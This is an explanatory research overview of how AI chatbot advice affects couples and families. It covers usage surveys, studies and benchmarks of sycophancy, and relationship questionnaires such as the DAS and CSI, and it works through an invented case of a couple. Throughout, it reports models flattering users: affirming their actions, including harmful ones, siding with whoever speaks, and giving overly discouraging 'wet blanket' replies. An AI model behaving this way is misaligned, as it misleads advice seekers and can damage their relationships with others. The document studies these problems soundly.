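# Measuring how AI advice affects couples and families

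## How AI advice can reach a relationship

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude what to do about their partners, parents and children. Most evaluations of this advice score only the chatbot's reply. Few researchers have studied whether the couple or family gets on better or worse afterwards. The House of Lords Library, which briefs the upper house of the British Parliament, describes the evidence on how AI affects human relationships as limited.

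An invented example shows how many steps can separate a chatbot's reply from its effect on a relationship. Nadia and Tom have lived together for four years. One Thursday Tom mentions that his mother is coming on Saturday to stay for ten days. Nadia shouts at him in front of two dinner guests and goes to bed angry. Before she sleeps, she describes the evening to a chatbot. She mentions the short notice but leaves out her shouting and the fact that she told Tom in the spring that his mother was welcome any time. The chatbot replies that Tom has ignored her boundaries and owes her an apology. By morning she is surer that he is at fault. She decides not to speak to him until he apologises, and stays silent for three days. Tom, who doesn't know about the chatbot, takes the silence as punishment. He spends most of the visit out of the house with his mother and stops telling Nadia his plans. Four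 months later the couple quarrel and talk less than they used to.

Nadia is the advice seeker and Tom is the partner. If she had written about her father or son, that person would be the relative. There are six stages between the chatbot and the state of their home four months later, and a researcher could measure each one.

| Stage | Nadia and Tom | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Nadia reads that Tom owes her an apology | Raters judge how far the text takes her side |
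| Belief | She grows surer that Tom is at fault | She rates how far she was in the right, before and after reading |
| Intention | She decides to wait for an apology | She rates how willing she is to apologise herself |
| Action | She stays silent for three days | She keeps a daily diary, or answers questions a week later |
| Partner's response | Tom withdraws | Tom fills in a questionnaire of his own |
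| Relationship months later | Fewer quarrels, less talk | Both answer questions about satisfaction and conflict |

### Where the chain can break

A good score at one stage does not guarantee a good score at the next, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 people in Nadia's position intend to apologise after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and 70 of 100 do after talking to a better one. If half of those who intend to apologise do so, and nobody else does, 25 people apologise in the first case and 35 in the second. If six in ten partners take the apology well, that leaves 15 couples and 21 couples. If one in three well-received apologies changes how the relationship is going four months later, the totals are five and seven. The better chatbot has led 20 more people to intend to apologise but has helped only two more couples.

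Real rates could be better than these, but they could also be worse, because the arithmetic assumes that the chatbot's reply affects only the first step. Tom may respond less well to an apology that Nadia copies word for word from a chatbot than to a clumsy one of her own. In that case, the better chatbot could increase the number of people who intend to apologise and still reduce the number of partners who forgive them.

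Real cases show problems at several stages. One is the question, because the reply depends heavily on what the advice seeker asks. *He said, she said, it said*, a first-person piece from Michigan Public that NPR, the American public radio network, produced in 2025, describes an example. A reporter recorded a tense conversation with her boyfriend, David, and uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT. She concluded from the reply that she was carrying a burnout level of emotional labour, the work of managing feelings in a relationship. David was incredulous, and she read his reaction as deflection. Later she told the chatbot to avoid blame, gave it a message from David and asked what was missing on her own side. This time the answer seemed accurate to her: David had been making her dinners when she worked late and setting his own work aside for her. She had used the same chatbot both times and formed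 nearly opposite beliefs about who was doing the work in the relationship, and providing a full transcript had not prevented the first.

The reporter also consulted Faith Drew, a marriage and family therapist, who called the situation a case of triangulation, which means bringing in a third person, or a chatbot, to ease tension between two people. Drew saw value in it as long as the advice seeker goes back to the partner, but she warned that someone could take the problem to the AI and never deal with it with the other person. In that case, the advice affects only what the seeker believes. The seeker may feel calmer and rate the conversation highly even though nothing has happened between the couple.

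Experimenters have gone a stage further by measuring people's intentions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that exposure to sycophantic AI, which affirms a user's actions or views more than the facts warrant, made people less willing to take steps to repair a conflict. The researchers suggest this is because non-sycophantic replies more often prompted the user to consider the other person's point of view. Nadia's reply contained no such prompt. But stated willingness does not always match what people later do, since some apologise after saying they won't and many never make the apology they promised.

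The partner's response is the hardest stage to predict from the AI's reply, because the partner may react to something that is not in it. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes how Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, discovered that her boyfriend had been venting to ChatGPT about their relationship and had written that he was not proud of her. She felt as if she were dating both him and a robot. She was hurt by what he had confided and by his confiding it to a chatbot, and a more balanced reply would not have changed that. In a happier case from the same article, Keven Cotton, who works for a theatre company in Washington, found that ChatGPT helped him see how he and his wife might have misread each other in a disagreement. He credited therapy with teaching him to use the tool for something other than validation,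 which suggests that the same reply could help one couple and harm another, depending on how the advice seeker approaches it.

### Rupture and repair

Rupture means a lasting worsening of a relationship, such as escalating conflict, withdrawal, estrangement or separation, so one bad evening does not qualify. Nadia and Tom's distance from each other four months later is a rupture, even though neither has moved out and they quarrel less often. A study that counted only arguments would have classified their relationship as improving.

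Repair covers both the actions people take to restore a relationship after conflict, such as apologising or changing their behaviour, and any recovery that follows. The actions can happen without the recovery, as when Nadia apologises but Tom stays cold. A repair intention is a stated willingness to apologise, put things right or change, which researchers measure before anyone has acted.

Psychotherapy researchers use "rupture" and "repair" differently. For them, a rupture is a strain or breakdown in the working relationship between client and therapist, as when a client feels criticised and goes quiet, and repair is the process by which the two get past it. The two uses get confused because chatbots also act as therapists, and a user can fall out with one. The effect of advice on couples and families concerns only Nadia's relationship with Tom, which could stay the same even if she lost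 all patience with her chatbot.

A rupture in a relationship can leave someone better off. For example, someone who leaves a violent partner after asking a chatbot for help may be much safer. A study that counted every separation as a harm would count that advice as a failure.

### How many people ask

The most detailed public count comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Its researchers drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own personal lives, excluding requests for general information. About 6% qualified, or 37,657 conversations, and 12% of those, some 4,500, were about relationships. That is about seven in every thousand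 of the filtered conversations. The figure leaves out some advice relevant to families, because parenting was a separate category and each conversation counted only under its most prominent subject.

One figure for ChatGPT is about ten times as high as Anthropic's. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee had shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems, which comes to roughly 7% of all ChatGPT conversations. The two companies have different users, and OpenAI's category is also wider because it includes "other interpersonal problems", so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the definition.

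Measuring the share of people who use AI for advice, rather than the share of conversations that involve it, requires a survey. In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults by the research firm Opinium. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% of those polled, and 42% of the Generation Z adults among them, use AI chatbots for personal guidance.

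American polls vary widely around that number. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 15% of Americans had used AI for personal advice. A few days later, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 25% had sought advice from AI on "a personal matter". Both questions could cover careers or health as well as relationships. The most relevant question is in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months, including some who only wanted entertainment. Of that group, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships. Multiplying the two gives about 8% of internet-using adults, or some twenty million people.

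The way people ask varies as much as it did for the NPR reporter. One person in the Elon survey wrote that they told the chatbot about a relationship and asked "how to fix it and what did I do wrong?" Another told ChatGPT about a recurring argument with a boyfriend and said that it "validates my feelings with reasoning."

### What it takes to show an effect

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot show how people acted on the guidance, whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. The last of these concerns the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the advice. Had Nadia not opened the chatbot that night, she might have phoned her sister, slept on it and apologised at breakfast, or stayed silent for a week. Nobody, including Nadia, can observe what she would have done. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026),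 about half of the participants thought that AI guidance had little or no effect on their relationships, while the other half thought that it helped. One woman in the first group said that "at least it hasn't made it worse." She may be right, but people in a relationship that stays level cannot tell whether the advice saved it from decline or kept it from getting better.

A randomised trial gets round the problem by comparing groups. Researchers recruit many people in Nadia's position and randomly choose which of them receive AI advice. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including how bad the quarrel was and how ready people already were to apologise. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would not ensure this similarity. Those who ask a machine about their partner may be in worse relationships to begin with, and researchers could wrongly attribute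 that existing trouble to the advice.

The comparison arm is the group that does not receive the AI advice being tested, and what a trial can show depends on what this group gets instead. Its members might get nothing, a page of standard advice, a talk with a friend, or a chatbot with different instructions. A trial that compares a flattering chatbot with a neutral one can show which does better, but not whether either is better than having no chatbot, and both might be worse.

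To express how far apart the groups end up, researchers often use the effect size d:

d = (average of the advice group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the advice group averages 64 on a satisfaction questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100, the comparison group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, which researchers by convention call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the advice group would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the advice had no effect. Dividing by the spread allows comparisons between studies that used different questionnaires, but it does not make different stages of the chain interchangeable. A d of 0.5 for willingness to apologise an hour after the conversation may matter less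 to a couple than a d of 0.1 for satisfaction four months later.

Most of the scores that go into such sums are self-reports, people's own answers about themselves. In the Opinium poll, for example, 54% of those who use AI for personal advice called it more helpful than their family and friends. Nadia might well have said the same the morning after the quarrel, because the reply took her side. Researchers need self-reports because only Nadia can say how satisfied she is, but her answers on Tom's behalf are weak evidence.

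If Nadia feels better after three days of silence and Tom feels worse, researchers who ask only Nadia will record an improvement. They can avoid this error by studying the dyad, which means treating two people, such as a couple or a parent and child, as one unit. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a small study in which ten couples used software to look back together at an argument they had had by text message. Both partners had to agree to take part, and if either withdrew, the session ended for both. Thirteen of the twenty participants had already used AI tools after conflicts. For most statistical purposes, the sample is closer to ten than to twenty, because two people who share a relationship, and often the same quarrel, tend to give related answers.

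## Scoring the reply and the user's intentions

Most evaluations score only the chatbot's reply, because a study of couples takes months and needs both partners to agree to it, while a researcher can send a chatbot thousands of written dilemmas in a day and grade the replies. A few experiments also measure users' beliefs and intentions.

### How often replies affirm the user

One way to grade the reply that Nadia received is to ask whether it approves of what she did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026, does this with a measure called the action endorsement rate:

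action endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that clearly do not)

Replies that take no clear position are left out of both counts. If a model answers 1,000 people, approves of what 200 of them did, disapproves in 100 cases and takes no clear position in the other 700, its rate is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies and checked its labels against those of human raters.

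They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several that anyone can download, on three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 open-ended requests for advice that people had also answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all 2,000 posts. The third contained 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document or forging a supervisor's signature.

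On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, the human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows each model's difference from that rate, 48 on average. If the differences are in percentage points, the average model endorsed about 87% of the actions; if they are relative increases, it endorsed about 58%. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases and the human rate was zero. The human rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so it doesn't measure how often people in general would side with the writer. On the harmful statements, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time on average.

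The endorsement rate covers only replies that took a clear position. On the requests for advice, the median model took one in 885 of its 3,027 replies, which is fewer than a third. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice hear something less definite, so the rate does not mean that 87 in every 100 are told they acted well. It also doesn't measure how people react to the less definite replies.

The Reddit posts are also easier to judge than many real questions, because forum readers who had only the writer's account still found enough in it to condemn the writer. Nadia's message would not have been in that set, since she left out both her shouting and her invitation to Tom's mother. A model could score perfectly on the Reddit posts and still mislead someone whose account leaves out their own fault.

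### Siding with whoever is speaking

When a model approves of something that Reddit condemned, one possible explanation is flattery. Another is that the model learned different moral norms in training, by which the writer was right. To separate the two, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test questions and scoring rules) that presents the same conflict from both sides.

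The benchmark rests on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. On this view a reply is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming them or by avoiding anything that would challenge them. Three of the benchmark's four measures compare how often models and people write replies of a certain kind. On the same 3,027 requests for advice, the averages were:

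| Measure | What counts | Models | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The reply tells users that their feelings or views are justified | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | The reply hedges or makes vague suggestions where it could give clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | The reply accepts the user's description of the problem without questioning it | 88% | 60% |

A model's score is the difference between its rate and the human rate, so zero means it protects face about as often as people do. Zero is a modest target because people accepted the user's framing in 60% of cases, and some of those framings were presumably wrong.

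The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, uses pairs of posts. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had found the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post as the other party might tell it. The model being tested then judges each version separately, answering only whether the writer is at fault. For Nadia and Tom, this would mean showing the model her account of the Thursday dinner in one conversation and his in another. The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds neither writer at fault. Since Reddit readers had picked a clear side in every conflict, a model with firm views of its own, even unusual ones, should rarely clear both writers.

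On average, the 11 models cleared both sides in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, and 68% for a small Llama model from Meta. Choosing verdicts by coin toss would give 25%. Because the score counts only pairs in which both sides are cleared, a model that found everyone at fault would score zero without having any consistent view of who was right, and a model that was merely lenient would appear to flatter users.

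Rewriting the posts adds another source of error. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project that audited the benchmark, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. If a rewrite drops the insult that made the other party guilty, a model has good reason to clear that party. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

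Researchers also tend to test a different product from the one people use. Most send their questions through an API, which lets software communicate directly with the model, while the public types into an app or website where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 posts and 1,000 flipped pairs from ELEPHANT through both channels. Pooled over the four measures, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 82% of cases on its website and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 57% and 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek's model was less sycophantic on its website (61%) than through the API (68%), mainly because it cleared both parties in only 43% of pairs on the website but 82% through the API.

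Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the websites caused the gaps, but their result means that a published score may be quite inaccurate for the version someone in Nadia's position would use. One reply also doesn't reliably predict the next. They put every question to each website three times, and for validation, indirectness and framing, all three answers got the same label in 76% of cases. The one-word verdicts were more consistent, with all three agreeing 91% of the time.

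### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic graded conversations its own users had held with Claude, rather than forum posts whose writers had asked strangers for a verdict. Its sample included 37,657 requests for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, or roughly 1,100 conversations. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In some of the relationship cases, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing one side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

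The 25% is compatible with the 51% for Reddit posts because the two figures have different denominators. Anthropic's includes every relationship conversation, many of them ones in which the user had done nothing wrong and asked for no approval, while the Reddit set contains only people whom a crowd had judged to be at fault. Anthropic's graders were also Claude models, and staff checked only a small share of their labels by hand. A transcript does not show what the user left out, whether a person or a model grades it. If Nadia's conversation had been in the sample, a grader might have found that Claude was too sure of Tom's guilt, but the transcript would not have shown that Nadia had invited his mother herself.

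Users contribute to these replies. They pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. In one case, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer when they objected. Single-question benchmarks such as ELEPHANT miss this kind of failure because they don't include user pushback.

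Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios for training its next models. To test the new model, its researchers took real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave the new model the first part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. This makes the test harder, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, and a sycophantic opening makes it harder for them to be frank.

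In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test used conversations chosen because they had gone wrong, so the 25% rate for everyday conversations may not have halved. Anthropic also notes that much else changed between the two models, so the effect of the new training data is unknown.

Figures for later models are less specific. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on Sonnet 4.6, but it also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The executive summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no sycophancy rate for relationship advice.

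The wet-blanket replies point to a limit of any score that counts only affirmation. A company could reduce the score to zero by training a model to disapprove of everyone, including advice seekers who are in the right. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions. Telling a model to be less validating removed validation even where it was appropriate. When they told the model to be less validating only where appropriate, it tended to apply the instruction to nearly every question or to almost none.

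A reply can avoid flattery and still be unskilful. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on written scenarios containing ruptures, the therapists' term for strains in the relationship between client and counsellor. The models were good at naming the type of rupture, but the 22 mental health experts who took part rated the models' attempts to repair it as only moderately effective, with weaknesses in timing, depth and sensitivity to context.

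### Why users' ratings are weak evidence

A company could evaluate its advice by asking the people who receive it whether it is good. In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, Manchanda, Moharir and colleagues (2026) showed 102 American adults a relationship problem adapted from Reddit and the advice Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had given on it. Satisfaction averaged 4.24 out of 5 for Gemini and 4.15 for GPT-5. Participants also rated both models as reliable and helpful, and their general attitude to AI improved slightly after reading.

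These ratings are weak evidence of whether the advice would help a couple. Everyone judged the same hypothetical problem, so nobody had anything at stake or could compare the advice with what they knew of their own partner. The participants saw no human advice, so a friend's reply might also have scored above 4. People who already liked AI tended to give higher ratings. The correlation between prior attitude and satisfaction was 0.35 for both models, so prior attitude accounts for about 12% of the variation in satisfaction ratings (0.35 squared).

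More seriously, ratings can rise as advice gets worse. In the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, in the figures the researchers highlight. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. A company that chose between the two versions by user rating would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair a conflict.

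This may already have happened on a small scale. Developers train models partly on preference data, which consists of pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. When Cheng and colleagues scored such pairs for 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. The gaps are modest, but training on many such pairs would push a model toward validating and indirect replies.

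### What the replies do to beliefs and intentions

Those three experiments, with 2,405 American participants in total, are the main evidence on the belief and intention stages. Two used vignettes, short written stories in which participants imagined themselves as one of the people. The researchers adapted four conflicts from Reddit in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their actions in the story or agreed with the Reddit readers. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair matters by apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing their own behaviour.

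The vignette experiments also tested two possible remedies. In one, half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written them all. Neither change reliably altered how much sycophancy affected people's sense of being right or their repair intentions. Labelling the reply as AI-written would probably not protect Nadia much, even if it lowered her opinion of the advice.

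In the third experiment, which came closer to real use, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The researchers instructed the AI either to affirm users' actions or to disapprove of them, and set the affirming version to endorse actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after sycophantic AI | Repair intention, after sycophantic AI |
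|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, varying the style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Vignettes, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare the group that saw sycophantic replies with the group that saw disapproving ones. In the live chat, the two groups differed by 0.49 points on the seven-point scale in repair intention (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75) and by 1.03 points in feeling right (0.81 to 1.26).

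The two results are easier to compare as effect sizes. If the 800 people were split evenly, the widths of the intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.9 points for repair intention and 1.6 for feeling right. Dividing the gaps by these gives a d of about 0.26 for repair intention and 0.63 for feeling right, so the conversation affected people's belief that they were right more than twice as much as it affected what they intended to do. Someone can become more certain they were right and still plan to apologise because they want the quarrel to end.

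The effects in the live chat were also smaller than those in the vignettes. People know far more about their own conflicts than about a story they have just read, and many had probably made up their minds before the chat began. The choice of vignettes may also have exaggerated the effect, because in all of them a crowd thought the user was wrong and GPT-4o had disagreed.

Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. Some participants will have treated the other person badly, so a drop in their willingness to apologise looks like a loss. Others had probably been mistreated, and a disapproving AI may have persuaded some of them to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. Repair intention is a sensible measure on average, but a higher score is not better for every participant.

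Participants in the vignette experiments also wrote a letter to the other person in the story. In the non-sycophantic group, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. Writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number on a scale, so this measure comes closer to behaviour than the ratings do. However, the analysis was exploratory rather than a main test, and participants did not have to give their letters to a real person, as Nadia would have had to with Tom.

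### A disapproving AI or a neutral one

The comparison arm in these experiments was an AI that disapproved of what the user had done. The measured gap is therefore the sum of two effects:

disapproving − affirming = (disapproving − neutral) + (neutral − affirming)

Suppose repair intention averages 5.0 after a disapproving AI and 4.5 after an affirming one. If it would have been 5.0 after a neutral AI, affirmation caused the whole gap. If it would have been 4.5, the gap arose only because criticism made people more willing to apologise. The experiments cannot distinguish between these cases because they had no neutral arm. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

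Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral AI to separate the effect of affirming people from the effect of failing to challenge them. Because ordinary models tend to be sycophantic, they built the neutral version in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without being told to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language.

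Using this comparison in an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested for the expected harm, that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI would make people think worse of the other person in a conflict. The conversation did not increase the blame they placed on that person or reduce their perspective-taking (their effort to see the conflict from the other side).

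The sample was probably large enough to make the null result on blame informative. With two equal groups, a study of 1,099 people has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17, well below the 0.26 for repair intention in the live chat. But the null result on blame doesn't rule out an effect on repair. Nadia could blame Tom no more than before and still feel better about her own part in the quarrel, and that alone might stop her apologising. Ibrahim and colleagues also report the study only in a brief footnote to their main results and don't give the size of the estimates.

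If readers take neutral replies as quiet approval, both groups that Ibrahim and colleagues compared may have felt somewhat affirmed, which would shrink any difference between them. The null result would then be better evidence that neutrality is hard to achieve than that flattery is harmless.

Some effects remain when the comparison is a neutral AI. In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally turn to. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when the person they chose was a friend or family member than when it was a romantic partner. This resembles Faith Drew's worry about advice seekers who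 never go back to the other person.

The two sets of experiments support a narrower claim than the headline about sycophancy. People told by an AI that they were wrong are more willing to apologise than people told they were right. It is still unknown whether a flattering AI makes people less willing to repair a conflict than an even-handed one would, or whether either does better than no AI. Answering both questions would take a trial that measured this willingness in four groups, three using an affirming, neutral or disapproving AI and one using none. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had four such groups, but willingness to repair a conflict was not among its main outcomes.

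### From intention to action

Even a secure result on repair intention would not tell us how many people go on to apologise. Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and behaviour for decades, mostly outside relationships. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then recorded what they did. The average change in intention was d = 0.66, and the change in behaviour that followed was a little over half that size, at d = 0.36.

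If the same proportion held for the live chat, the effect of 0.26 on repair intention would mean an effect of about 0.14 on repair itself. Assuming a bell curve, about 56% of the people who had talked to the disapproving AI would do more to repair the conflict than the average person who had talked to the sycophantic one. A trial would need about 800 people in each group to detect an effect that small with 80% power, twice as many as the live chat had.

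The true figure could be higher or lower than this. Many of the pooled experiments concerned health habits such as exercise, which people can take up on their own and try again the next day if they fail. An apology needs the other person to be present and willing to listen, and it gets harder the longer someone waits. In the live chat, participants discussed past conflicts, some of which may have been over for years, so a high repair intention might never have led to action. On the other hand, an apology takes only a minute, while an exercise habit takes months of effort, so a person who means to apologise tonight may be more likely to follow through than one who means to start running.

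## Measuring satisfaction, conflict, violence and separation in couples

Researchers have to measure the relationship itself to find out what follows an apology or three days of silence. Psychologists developed tools for this long before chatbots existed. Most are questionnaires that each partner fills in alone, and others use diaries or recordings of couples arguing. The same advice could improve one of these scores and worsen another, as with Nadia and Tom, who now quarrel less but also talk less.

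### Satisfaction

Graham Spanier published the Dyadic Adjustment Scale (DAS) in 1976, and researchers still use it widely. Its 32 questions give a total score from 0 to 151, and couples who get on better score higher. *Untangling Relational Ties*, a study of lesbian and gay couples, lists thirteen questions on how far the partners agree about important matters, ten on satisfaction, five on shared activities and four on affection and sex. Researchers have used various cutoffs for distress, from 92 to 107.

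The Dyadic Adjustment Scale (DAS) combines questions about agreement and satisfaction, which makes its total score hard to interpret. Two people who disagree about money and religion lose points even if they enjoy each other's company. One of the satisfaction questions is about how often the partners have discussed or considered divorce or separation, so anyone who uses the DAS to predict separation is partly predicting it from whether the partners have already discussed or considered it.

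The DAS produces consistent scores. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people answer a scale's questions consistently. *A Study of Mental Health and Dyadic Adjustment Between Smokers and Nonsmokers* lists a reliability of 0.96 for the whole DAS and 0.94 for its satisfaction questions, but only 0.73 for its four affection questions.

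The Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI) came out of an attempt to get more precision from fewer questions. Funk and Rogge (2007), in *Testing the ruler with item response theory*, gave 5,315 people online eight existing questionnaires and 75 further questions, which made a pool of 180. They then applied item response theory, a way of estimating how much each question reveals about people at different levels of satisfaction. For a question with only two answers, a common version of the model is:

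P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's satisfaction, b is the level of satisfaction at which half of people answer yes, and a describes how sharply the answers change around that level. The information from the question is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest for people whose satisfaction is close to b. For people at b, a question with an a of 3 gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 units of information and a question with an a of 1 gives 0.25, so it would take nine of the second to replace one of the first. Questions with more than two answers need a separate b for each step between answers, but the principle is the same.

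The Dyadic Adjustment Scale (DAS) and the older Marital Adjustment Test gave relatively poor precision for their length. Funk and Rogge built the Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI) from more informative questions, in versions of 32, 16 and 4 items. Less noise in the scores lets a trial detect a smaller difference with the same number of couples.

Each version of the Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI) has a cut-off below which researchers describe a person as distressed: 104.5 out of 161 for the longest version, 51.5 out of 81 for the CSI-16, and 13.5 out of 21 for the CSI-4. *Description, Scoring & Interpretation of Couple Therapy Measures* (Christensen, 2010) gives an average CSI-16 score of 61, with a standard deviation of 17, and says people seeking divorce typically score around 24. The cut-offs are useful for sorting people into groups, but someone who scores 13 on the CSI-4 is hardly different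 from someone who scores 14.

Funk and Rogge's participants were 27 years old on average, which leaves open whether the CSI works equally well for older couples. Quinn-Nilas (2022), in *Time for a Measurement Check-Up*, tested it on 640 married Canadians aged 40 to 59 and found that scores were comparable between men and women, parents and non-parents, and longer and shorter marriages. *A Rasch Analysis of the Couples Satisfaction Index*, however, found that some CSI-4 questions worked differently depending on age, gender identity and country among 186 people in intercultural relationships. The sample was small, and these differences matter less in a randomised trial, where both groups come from the same population, than in a comparison between countries.

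A single satisfaction score also doesn't measure good and bad feelings separately. Mattson, Rogge and colleagues (2012), in *The positive and negative semantic dimensions of relationship satisfaction*, found that these feelings form two separate dimensions, and that measuring both gave information the CSI-16 alone did not. A middling score could come from a couple who alternate between affection and fury or from a couple who no longer feel much either way. Nadia and Tom seem to be becoming the second kind of couple.

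### Is the change larger than measurement error?

Suppose Nadia filled in the CSI-4 a week before the dinner and again four months later. The wording of the questions comes from *Couple Questionnaire* (Christensen, 2009), a form for couples starting therapy.

| Question | Before | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of happiness, all things considered (0 to 6) | Very happy: 4 | Happy: 3 |
| "I have a warm and comfortable relationship with my partner" (0 to 5) | Almost completely true: 4 | Mostly true: 3 |
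| How rewarding the relationship is (0 to 5) | Mostly: 3 | Mostly: 3 |
| How satisfied she is in general (0 to 5) | Almost completely: 4 | Mostly: 3 |
| Total | 15 | 12 |

Her score has fallen by three points and crossed the cut-off of 13.5. Before concluding that she is less satisfied, a researcher has to check whether the fall could be noise. The usual tool is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax devised for judging the progress of therapy patients. It divides the change by the typical size of a change that measurement error alone would produce. Christensen gives a standard deviation of 4.7 and a reliability of 0.94 for the CSI-4, so the calculation runs:

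error in one score = 4.7 × √(1 − 0.94) = 1.15

error in the difference between two scores = 1.15 × √2 = 1.63

reliable change index = (12 − 15) ÷ 1.63 = −1.84

If nothing had really changed, the index would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Nadia's −1.84 is inside that range, so the drop in her score could be measurement error, even though it took her from "satisfied" to "distressed". A reliable change must exceed 1.96 × 1.63, or 3.2 points, which means at least four points because scores are whole numbers. If she had also called the relationship "somewhat" rewarding, her total would have been 11 and her index −2.45, enough to count as a reliable worsening.

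The alpha of 0.94 probably overstates the questionnaire's reliability. Alpha is calculated from answers people give in one sitting, and the four questions are nearly synonymous. A bad evening would lower all four answers together, and the dip would count as a real difference in the calculation. Giving the same people the questionnaire twice, a week or two apart, would better show how much scores drift on their own.

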